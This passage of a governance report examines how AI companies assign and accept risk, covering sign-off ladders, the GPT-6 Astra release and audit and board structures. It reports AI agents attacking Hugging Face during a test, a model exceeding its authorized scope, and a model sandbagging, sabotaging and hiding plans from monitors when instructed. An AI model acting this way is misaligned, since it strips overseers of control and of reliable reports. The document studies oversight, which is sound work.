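A risk owner in this sense manages a risk but does not necessarily have the right to accept it. Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, a risk owner would have no authority to go ahead if the controls could not keep the risk within the company's tolerance. The military standard sets no such limit, and a company that adopted risk owners without the fixed tolerance would not have one either.

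Two existing texts already provide for risk owners. xAI's framework does so in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to make executives responsible for managing the systemic risk created by the activities they run. These executives, such as the head of research, then assign parts of that responsibility to operational managers. The Code therefore divides responsibility by area of work, so a manager is responsible for one product or research field whether its risk is small or large.

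The drawback of this division is that the head of research, who owns the risk, also has to deliver the next model. The argument for it is that only the people who run the work can change it quickly, and that a separate safety officer without control of the budget would have responsibility but little power. Campos and colleagues' audit function is meant to correct for the owner's bias by having people outside the owner's group challenge decisions.

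### Sign-off for models used only inside a company

Release is the main decision point in most frameworks, but a model can cause harm before then. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and no customer was using them. A rule requiring a signature only before release would not have applied.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covered some internal use. It applied to internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, and it required a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the company's oversight. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews in 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for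 automating AI research.

OpenAI went further for Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and then limited its use for an initial period. Its monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a workload. The release procedure reserves decisions about risk for the top of the company, but these staff can halt a risky activity themselves, though they cannot approve one. This makes sense because a mistaken approval could do much more harm than a mistaken halt, which wastes some computing time.

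According to OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety reviews between stages, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at the research stage, when it is least sure of a model's behavior, and trains frontier models without live internet access. In the reviews, OpenAI grades the evidence by how many people and systems a model can reach and does not assign a different rank to each stage.

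OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared industry thresholds would likewise raise the burden of proof as capability increases. But it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site that cites TechCrunch.

A company could combine stages and ranks in a simple way. The following ladder is invented:

- The head of a research team signs for a sandboxed run of a model below High.
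- The executive in charge of research signs for a sandboxed run at High, or for employee use below High.
- The chief executive signs for employee use at High, and for any release.
- The board must also agree to any use of a model at Critical, including a sandboxed run.

Under this ladder, someone would have had to sign for the ExploitGym test before it began, just as the component acquisition executive would have had to sign before test drivers got into the truck with faulty brakes. Signing would have required someone to ask beforehand what the agents could reach if the sandbox failed, and to take responsibility for the answer, though the signature alone would not have contained them.

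The drawback is that a company may start thousands of training and test runs a month, and managers who sign that many forms soon stop reading them. A workable version would let one signature cover all runs with the same model, tools and isolation. Like military acceptance, it would require a new signature when any of these changed.

### What makes a risk acceptable

Under MIL-STD-882E, an official decides which risks are acceptable. Standards for civilian products tend to refer to society's moral views instead. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

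The civilian definition better describes what the public expects, but nobody can derive a number or a decision from the phrase "valid societal moral concepts". In practice, the manufacturer's engineers interpret it. They identify hazards and reduce the risk from each until they judge that it is no longer unreasonable, and the industry then treats the car as safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of unrelated hazards. The military definition is less appealing in principle but clearer in use, because it identifies an official whom a court, a legislature or a victim's family can ask for reasons.

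UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closest to the AI companies' position. It requires a safety case and highly recommends adding up the total risk, but lets whoever writes the safety case define how safe is safe enough. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives the writers latitude. OpenAI's framework gives its Leadership similar latitude with the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

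Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, compare the military and automotive traditions, with air defense missiles as their main example. They say a system can meet a criterion for acceptable risk without the public accepting it, because people also care about who benefits, how much they trust the operator and whether anyone consulted them. They prefer the word "tolerable" for the engineering judgment, to avoid confusion with public acceptance. They also note that the people a defense system puts at risk may not be the ones who decide to use it. For example, debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town that had no say in where the launcher went.

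Like the military, AI companies accept risks that fall on bystanders, but their risks could affect more people. The companies' frameworks have no equivalent of the military's user representative, and neither system has a representative for bystanders.

### When the acceptor has revenue at stake

An invented example shows how a company's interest can differ from the public's. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a month's work on its safeguards would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million and the delay would cost the company $300 million in revenue, so someone who counted everyone's losses would wait.

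But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If that is $100 billion, its expected loss from release is $100 million, less than the cost of the delay, so it would release the model. With these figures, the two interests conflict whenever the probability of disaster is between 6 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. Below that range, release serves both, and above it, waiting does. The range would be narrower if customers lost much more from the delay than they would have paid, and wider if the harm included deaths that no court could fully compensate. Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately enough to tell whether a real model falls below, within or above the range.

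Koopman and Widen describe a case of this kind in San Francisco. The fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders, for example by stopping in their way. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the city's heaviest loads of emergency calls. The companies continued to test there, presumably because it is downtown. No one showed that the delays had injured anybody, but the companies benefited from the testing while residents who needed an ambulance bore the risk.

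One objection to having an outside official accept risks is that only the company understands its model well enough to judge it, so the official would depend on the company's own reports. The military has the same problem with its contractors, yet only the government may accept the risk. The government still depends on the contractor's reports, but the contractor must convince someone who will not profit from the sale.

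Military officials have schedules to keep, but their position is easier than a chief executive's because they have no investors expecting sales to grow, and they work for a government that would bear much of the cost of a disaster.

The most common reply is that if a careful company waits, a less careful one will release something similar, so waiting costs money and saves nobody. Braun and colleagues discuss a parallel argument about defense systems. They distinguish the risk a weapon creates from the risk posed by the enemy it defends against, and argue that a large enough reduction in the enemy's threat can justify the weapon. They add that the enemy's threat is extremely hard to calculate, and that a new weapon may itself influence it, as in an arms race. An AI company's claim about its rivals has both weaknesses. The company is also estimating a threat whose size determines whether it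 may sell its own product.

A company's conduct is better evidence than its arguments, and some companies have given up revenue. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, acknowledged that this weakened its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These decisions show that executives with revenue at stake sometimes accept less risk than they could. But Altman and Brockman argue for common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. They seem to share the critics' view that a company's restraint is unreliable when its competitors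 do not have to match it.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Nobody at the company, including its executives, could accept the risk of continuing without them unless the company changed the policy. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 withdrew the promise for any time when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

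The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead, with more influence over the technology and its rules. A company might also contribute more to safety research with a frontier model than without one. If these claims are right, the old promise could have increased total risk in the situation it was written for.

One argument against Anthropic's rule is that it exempts any developer without a significant lead. At most one company can have such a lead at a time, so if every developer adopted the rule, no more than one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. Developers are also most likely to cut corners in a close race, so the commitment would be weakest when people outside the companies most needed it.

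A lead is also hard to verify because it depends partly on unreleased models, whereas OpenAI's clause on marginal risk depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can observe. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI has proposed, would not easily show who is ahead. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories, and the scores OpenAI published come from internal code that nobody else can check, InfoCom reports.

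The change brought Anthropic closer in one respect to the military standard, which also lets a senior enough official accept a High risk. But the military official has to accept a specific residual risk on a specific system. An executive who relies on the exception must also assess competitors, and has more freedom the stronger they appear.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to restricted release

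OpenAI's documents on Astra show how one company handled its first Critical model. OpenAI took precautions on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. This followed a practice it had described in May of treating a model as over a threshold unless it could establish otherwise.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to state its conclusion without a double negative. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox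 and ran commands on the computer underneath.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, reported two comparisons in the model's favor:

- On a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials. Astra never did.

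The refusal figure means that about 1 request in 12 got past the model, so OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch those. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported less reassuring results about monitoring. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to misbehave.

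OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but not for every use. It initially gave the advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to a small group of testers, with a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. This is a kind of escalation tier for customers, in which OpenAI let fewer people use the more dangerous capabilities and wanted to know more about those users. The military matrix has no direct counterpart to this, although a military program can similarly accept a risk for trained test crews before accepting it for ordinary units.

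The announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September use "we" and do not identify who made the decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have recommended release and the chief executive or a designate should have approved it, but outsiders cannot tell from these announcements whether the group agreed, asked for changes or was overruled. A military hazard log would name the official who accepted the risk, although the public would not usually see the log either.

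Later changes also raise the question of whether a risk must be accepted again. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously gives the model many more chances to go wrong than a user who asks occasional questions. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, but the company itself decides whether a change is that significant.

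### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The release had been planned for October. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

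The reported reason has little to do with capability tiers. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical and on sale, so a similar rating would not have kept its successor from being released. But OpenAI's framework also requires evidence that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. One way to provide it is to show that the model consistently follows instructions that rule out such harm, and a model that exceeds its authority undermines that argument. The episode therefore suggests that the judgment about safeguards can stop a release when the tier alone would not.

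OpenAI's decision to wait is also the best available evidence that an executive with revenue at stake can refuse a risk. The evidence is limited because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a company without a recent flagship would have lost more. The decision was also easier to reverse than a military refusal to accept a High risk, since OpenAI could release the model whenever it was satisfied.

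Again, no official account identifies who made the decision. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework is firmer, since every covered model's report goes to the group. The looser wording may only reflect the style of a blog post, or the group may no longer see every case.

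### Rewriting the rules while applying them

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company designated and released Astra under the old text, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. The current rules are spread across the 2025 framework, the regulatory framework of May 2026 and separate posts on safety cases and reviews.

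A rewrite could resolve a criticism that predates Astra. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman thought the second version clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he found that it generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that it was not much of a commitment. If the new text required, for example, that no more than 1 in 500 skilled attackers get past the safeguards at Critical, the Safety Advisory Group could compare each report with that limit. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but the board would know that the accepted risk exceeded a published limit.

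## The three lines of defense model

A board can enforce a limit on risk only if it knows how much risk the company is taking, and most of what it knows comes from the executives it oversees. Banks and many other companies address this problem by dividing risk management among three groups, called lines of defense. The first line runs the activities that create risk and is responsible for managing that risk. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and checks whether risk management works.

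Nobody is sure where the model came from. Schuett (2022), who proposed it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found that it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003, in either a report by a British financial regulator or an academic paper. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it.

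### How internal auditors define the model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) adopted the model in a 2013 position paper, according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. The 2020 revision, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, drops "of defense" from the name and also covers how risk management helps an organization reach its goals.

In the model, a governing body, usually a board of directors, answers to the organization's stakeholders. It decides how much risk the organization is willing to take, delegates the work to management and sets up an internal audit function. Managers in the first line deliver the products or services and remain responsible for the risks even when specialists help them. People in the second line provide expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. Their leaders, such as a chief risk officer, may report directly to the board, and in some industries, notably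 banking, the law requires this. Even so, the IIA considers the second line part of management, and never fully independent of it, because its advice feeds into management's decisions.

Internal auditors have to be independent of management. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who leads the auditors. The board also approves the auditors' plan and budget, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. The auditors have unrestricted access to people and data. They do not make management's decisions or assess any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible.

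The IIA uses "lines" to mean roles, not departments or stages. All three operate at the same time, and one person may have both first-line and second-line duties. In Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, a compliance specialist welcomes this admission that the boundaries can blur. The flexibility makes the model easy to adopt but makes a company's claim to use it less informative. A company with a strong, separate risk department fits the model, and so does one whose product managers check their own work, provided that both have independent auditors.

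### The three lines at an AI company

Schuett wrote his 2022 paper for large technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and for smaller research labs, which at the time included OpenAI and DeepMind. He assigned the roles as follows.

| Line | Who | Work on AI risk | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Managers of AI products, or research leads at a smaller lab; above them, the executives in charge of products or research | Identify, estimate and reduce risks; comply with laws and ethical commitments | Tell the board the overall level of risk, typically with risk registers and heat maps (colored risk matrices) |
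| Second | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance team | Write policies and templates, train staff, give specialist advice, monitor and challenge the first line | Chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit team under a chief audit executive | Audit the other two lines, commission outside audits or expert attacks on a model, look for loopholes in policies | Chief audit executive reports to the board's audit committee |

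Large technology companies already had risk and audit teams, but these mostly dealt with business risks such as lawsuits. Schuett proposes widening their duties, because a separate risk team for AI could leave it unclear who was responsible. A smaller lab would have to create risk and audit teams or give their duties to at least one person.

He suggests that companies should probably not assign second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This advice is hard to follow at a frontier AI company because safety researchers are often the only people outside the product teams who understand the models well enough to challenge them. A risk department without these researchers could lack the knowledge to use its authority to object.

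### One finding, followed through the lines

Schuett's argument relies heavily on the fact that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. An invented case shows what each line would do, using the figures from the pathogen example in the section on capability thresholds. The company in that example tolerates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Three weeks before training ends, a model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting jumps from 50 to 70 percent. The company's safeguards let about 1 attacker in 20 through, which was acceptable at the old score, but the limit at the new score is 1 in 50.

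In the first line, the research lead repeats the test, enters the result in the risk register and tells the chief scientific officer, who is responsible for the risk. They decide whether to pause training and which safeguards to strengthen. In the second line, the risk team asks whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, and the lawyers check whether the company must notify a regulator. The chief risk officer calculates that the yearly likelihood is now about 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the limit, and reports this to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

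The internal auditors examine how the company got these numbers. They find that the 1 in 20 figure comes from 40 attempts to get past the safeguards, 2 of which succeeded, and that all the attempts were made by colleagues of the people who built the safeguards. With so few attempts, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1 in 6, which would make the yearly likelihood about 1 in 1,200. The chief audit executive reports this to the board's audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer reports to the board how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

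The board can then press the executives to repeat the tests or delay the release, and ultimately replace the chief executive. The model does not specify which of these the board should do, or how large a risk must be before the board has to decide.

The process could break down before the board hears anything. The research lead might leave the result out of the register to protect the release date, so the risk team would have nothing to challenge. The audit might also come too late, since auditors normally follow a plan the board approved in advance. If the next review of safety testing were six months away, the model would probably be on sale by then.

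### Schuett's case for the model

Schuett (2022) claims that the three lines of defense model has three main benefits. It could reveal risks that nobody is managing, for example because two teams each assume the other is. It could expose practices that look good on paper but do not work, for instance if researchers can get around a rule on assessing a project's effects on society. It could also give the board a source of information other than the executives. He considers the second benefit one of the best arguments for the model.

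He thinks it plausible that gaps in responsibility contributed to some of the moderate and severe cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, but he knows of no public data that would show it. He expects little from several other possible benefits, such as a better reputation, easier hiring and cheaper loans, at least for smaller labs at the time he wrote.

His 2023 paper makes the case for the third line alone. It lists several reasons why a developer's tests of its own models could mislead:

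- The developer may not test for some abilities at all.
- Results from a laboratory may not predict behavior in the real world.
- The people who test a model are often the ones who built it and want to release it.
- A model might learn to hide an ability during tests.

Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and dispute optimistic interpretations. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Pausing is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors who interview staff and read their documents might find that staff are following the framework only as a formality.

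Two of Schuett's examples involve OpenAI. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and the directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett uses the case to show that poor information flow between a board and its executives can have serious consequences, though he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. He also thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the risk assessments OpenAI made during the six months it spent preparing GPT-4 for release. Fixing the flaws could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that a delay might benefit the company, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

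In another scenario, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who do not report to the research lead and can take the case to the board. This route also keeps dangerous technical details inside the company, but it ends at the board, which may side with management. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice recommended that the EU's AI Office also set up its own reporting channel for AI whistleblowers.

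### The limits of internal audit

Schuett admits that internal audit slows people down, and that executives and senior researchers may resist it if they fear it will find flaws in their work. Executives can also influence auditors informally, even when the auditors report to the board, so he wants outside auditors and testers as well. The benefits depend above all on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and he recommends doing both. He also argues that developers should not assess their own work and that frontier AI will eventually need regulation, which might require companies to have an internal audit function.

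He did not say how an audit function would operate from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question and compares three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Fast | High | High |
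| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of model weights, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but new ways to bypass safeguards can quickly make their findings obsolete. Developers also release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. At that rate, an annual audit would miss about two releases for every one it examined in time. More frequent audits would catch more releases but take more of the safety staff's time.

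Gomez and colleagues favor a hybrid arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The specialists supply skills and some independence, while the company can control how much each person sees. Auditors who can inspect code, logs and unreleased models give better assurance than those who see only policies and organization charts, but each additional person with access adds a security risk. The IIA's principle of unrestricted access is therefore harder to apply at an AI company than at a bank, because files leaked from an AI company could help someone build a weapon.

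### What went wrong in banks

British banks had three lines of defense on paper, but a parliamentary inquiry after the financial crisis found that the banks had blurred the boundaries between them. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) compared the banks' controls to "Potemkin villages" that gave the appearance of oversight without the reality. Some of the executives who best understood the risks had no access to the board or lacked the status to speak up. Senior bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

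The commission's remedies included giving the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board. It also wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or making a decision in a committee. This resembles the military rule that a named official accepts each risk. The three lines model describes kinds of work, but the commission thought banks also needed to know whom to hold responsible when the work went wrong.

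Similar problems have turned up since. Some risk professionals interviewed for an article in Enterprise Risk (2020) said that people in the first line did not see themselves as a line of defense and simply got on with their jobs. Interviewees also said the second line knew less than the first. According to *The three lines of defence*, a trade press article, senior risk managers at a London conference called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Some firms could not decide where to put information security staff or risk specialists working inside a business unit.

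Schuett's 2022 paper reviews the academic criticism. A 2015 study by Arndorfer and Minto argued that companies had rewarded the first line for profit more than for caution, that the second line was too close to the people making money and often lacked the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of internal audit depended on individuals. Other critics worried that the model creates false assurance, because each line can assume another has caught the problem. The second line may also not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

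Most of these weaknesses could be worse at a frontier AI company. The researchers who build a model know far more about it than a compliance officer could learn in a few months, and they may own shares whose value depends on the next release.

### What the evidence supports

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, in which firms that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. This may reflect good management in general and does not show that the public is safer.

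There is more research on internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, and passing an audit might make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better prevention of fraud. Auditors find fraud partly by comparing records with what happened, and they have much less to compare when they assess the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Another study suggested that auditors sometimes side with management instead of monitoring it.

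Schuett suggests that good evidence on the model is scarce because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to adopt it, and because companies implement it so differently that comparisons mean little. He regards the model's failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it. He also gives little weight to its continued popularity, since companies may keep it out of habit.

The model's defenders in the finance industry mostly blame its failures on how companies use it. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a note from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argue that the model's foundations are sound and that firms get poor results because they adopt it half-heartedly. This may be true, but it is difficult to disprove because anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation. The argument also gives AI companies little reassurance, since they would be implementing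 the model under more commercial pressure and with fewer trained people than banks.

The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, in *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence*, accepts that there may be no model that fits every organization. It argues that disputes over who is responsible for what can be healthy because they bring disagreements into the open. An AI company could get this benefit with little effort by asking its research, safety and legal teams to list the risks that each believes it owns. The company would then need to decide who owns any risk that appears on no list or on several.

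### Beside the military standard

The IIA's model has no severity categories, probability levels or matrix, and it doesn't require a more senior person to sign off on a higher risk. A company could follow the model and still let a research lead accept the risk of a catastrophe, as long as the risk team had objected and the auditors had reported on the process. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, requires a signature from a particular rank before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

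The three lines model includes an internal auditor, whereas the military procedure has no separate body that reviews each acceptance of risk. In the braking example, the program office raised a single Remote rating after the first winter. An internal auditor would look at many programs and check whether their Remote ratings regularly turn out too low, which would mean that officials had been accepting larger risks than they realized.

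The two systems could therefore work together at an AI company. The first line would score a risk, and the second line would challenge the score. The resulting score would determine how senior an executive must be to accept or refuse the risk. Auditors would later compare the scores with what happened. They could not also sign off on risks, because they would then be checking their own decisions.

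### Uptake in the EU and at AI companies

The EU's Code of Practice divides duties in a way that resembles the three lines. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists five levels of responsibility under the Code:

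- the board, or another independent body, in a supervisory role;
- the company's executive management;
- the operational teams;
- internal assurance providers such as internal auditors, if available;
- external assurance providers such as outside auditors, if available.

The words "if available" weaken the third line considerably. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must assign someone to assess whether their risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the Code lets companies choose who does the assessment, so a signatory could apparently comply without an internal audit department. METR (2025) also includes a part on risk responsibility in an example framework it wrote for companies to adapt.

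There is little public evidence that AI companies have adopted the model. Schuett reported in his 2022 paper that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had internal audit functions, though these often neglected the risks of AI to society. In his 2023 paper, he found no public evidence that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function for its own risk management, a chief risk officer or the three lines of defense, but he allowed that companies might have such functions under other names.

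Some companies' published arrangements partly fit the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of a second line's work, but its members lead other parts of the company, so some may be reviewing risks that their own departments create. Under the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw compliance and also helped decide whether to go ahead. The IIA allows one person to hold both roles, but that person could hardly give the board an independent view of the decision. Anthropic also created a team to demonstrate how its alignment methods could fail. This is close to an auditor's work, although Schuett does not describe the team as reporting to the board.

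In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone checked companies' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research tested particular models, and other assessors certified the companies' information security. These checks largely left out companies' internal use of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

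## Board risk committees

A chief risk officer or an internal auditor can warn the board that a model is too dangerous, but only the directors can overrule the chief executive. Boards meet a few times a year and also deal with strategy, pay and accounts, so many leave the detailed work on risk to a few of their members. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines a board risk committee as a permanent committee within the board that oversees the company's risk management practices.

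### What a committee can demand and block

Banks have the most specific rules. The Federal Reserve requires large US banks to have a risk committee whose chair has not recently worked for the bank. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The committee approves the bank's risk policies, meets at least once a quarter and receives reports from the chief risk officer, who answers to both the committee and the chief executive.

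A board risk committee can ask for documents, question executives, meet the auditors privately and hire its own advisers. Its power to block a decision depends on what the full board has delegated to it. In the pathogen example, the auditors estimate the yearly likelihood of a catastrophe at about 1 in 1,200, above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The committee could demand new tests and urge the other directors to delay the release, or stop the release if it had a veto.

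Directors of Delaware companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, also have a legal duty to monitor serious risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

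Directors' duty to oversee risk is fairly easy to meet, since those who set up a reporting system and pay attention to it are rarely liable for misjudging the reports they receive. Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but it did not fix the manufacturing problems that led to this one.

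### How an ethics board differs

An ethics board is any group a company sets up to promote ethical behavior. Its members need not be directors, and many have full-time jobs elsewhere. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices a company has to make.

| Design choice | Main options | How the choice affects risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors; oversee releases and publications; support risk assessments; review risk management; interpret ethics principles; hear from whistleblowers | Overseeing releases targets a decisive moment; reviewing risk management adds little if the company already has internal auditors |
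| Legal structure | A separate organization under contract, or a group of employees | An outside board is more independent; an inside one gets information more easily, but executives can disband it |
| Members | How they join and leave; their number, expertise, hours and pay | Bad appointments can destroy the board, and members need protection from removal over their decisions |
| Decisions | Voting rules; binding or advisory decisions | A very high quorum or majority favors inaction; binding decisions are probably more effective |
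| Resources | Funding, information, outside experts | A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, and may slant what it reports |

Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, with an annual budget of $20 million. The board has no say over the release of Meta's AI models.

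Even under a binding contract, a company that ignored its ethics board would at worst be legally liable for breach of contract, so it could release the model and pay damages. An ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, whereas a risk committee consists of directors, and the full board of directors can instruct or dismiss the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues would therefore ideally have an ethics board report to the risk committee. They regard ethics boards as an extra layer of defense that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company.

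An advisory board can do little when the company disagrees with it or appoints it carelessly, as two failures show. Google announced an eight-member council in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after employees protested two of the appointments. In 2022, the Taser maker Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon halted the project around the same time, so public resignation can have some effect, but members who resign lose their role in later decisions.

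### What the experts agreed on in 2023

The survey that Koessler and Schuett cited in favor of early risk assessment also covered risk committees. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 replied. They came mainly from AI companies (25), universities (13) and civil society (13), and some belonged to more than one group. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, they rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, taking a median of 11 minutes.

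| Practice | Answered | Strongly agreed | Agreed in total | Disagreed in total | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 51 | 92.2% | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 51 | 51.0% | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 54.1% | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 50.0% | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

The 81.1 percent agreement for a board risk committee was below the 85.2 percent average for all 50 practices. The statement was optional, and 14 people skipped it, so the 30 who agreed were 59 percent of the sample. The company employees rated a risk committee higher than an internal audit team, and the other respondents did the reverse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

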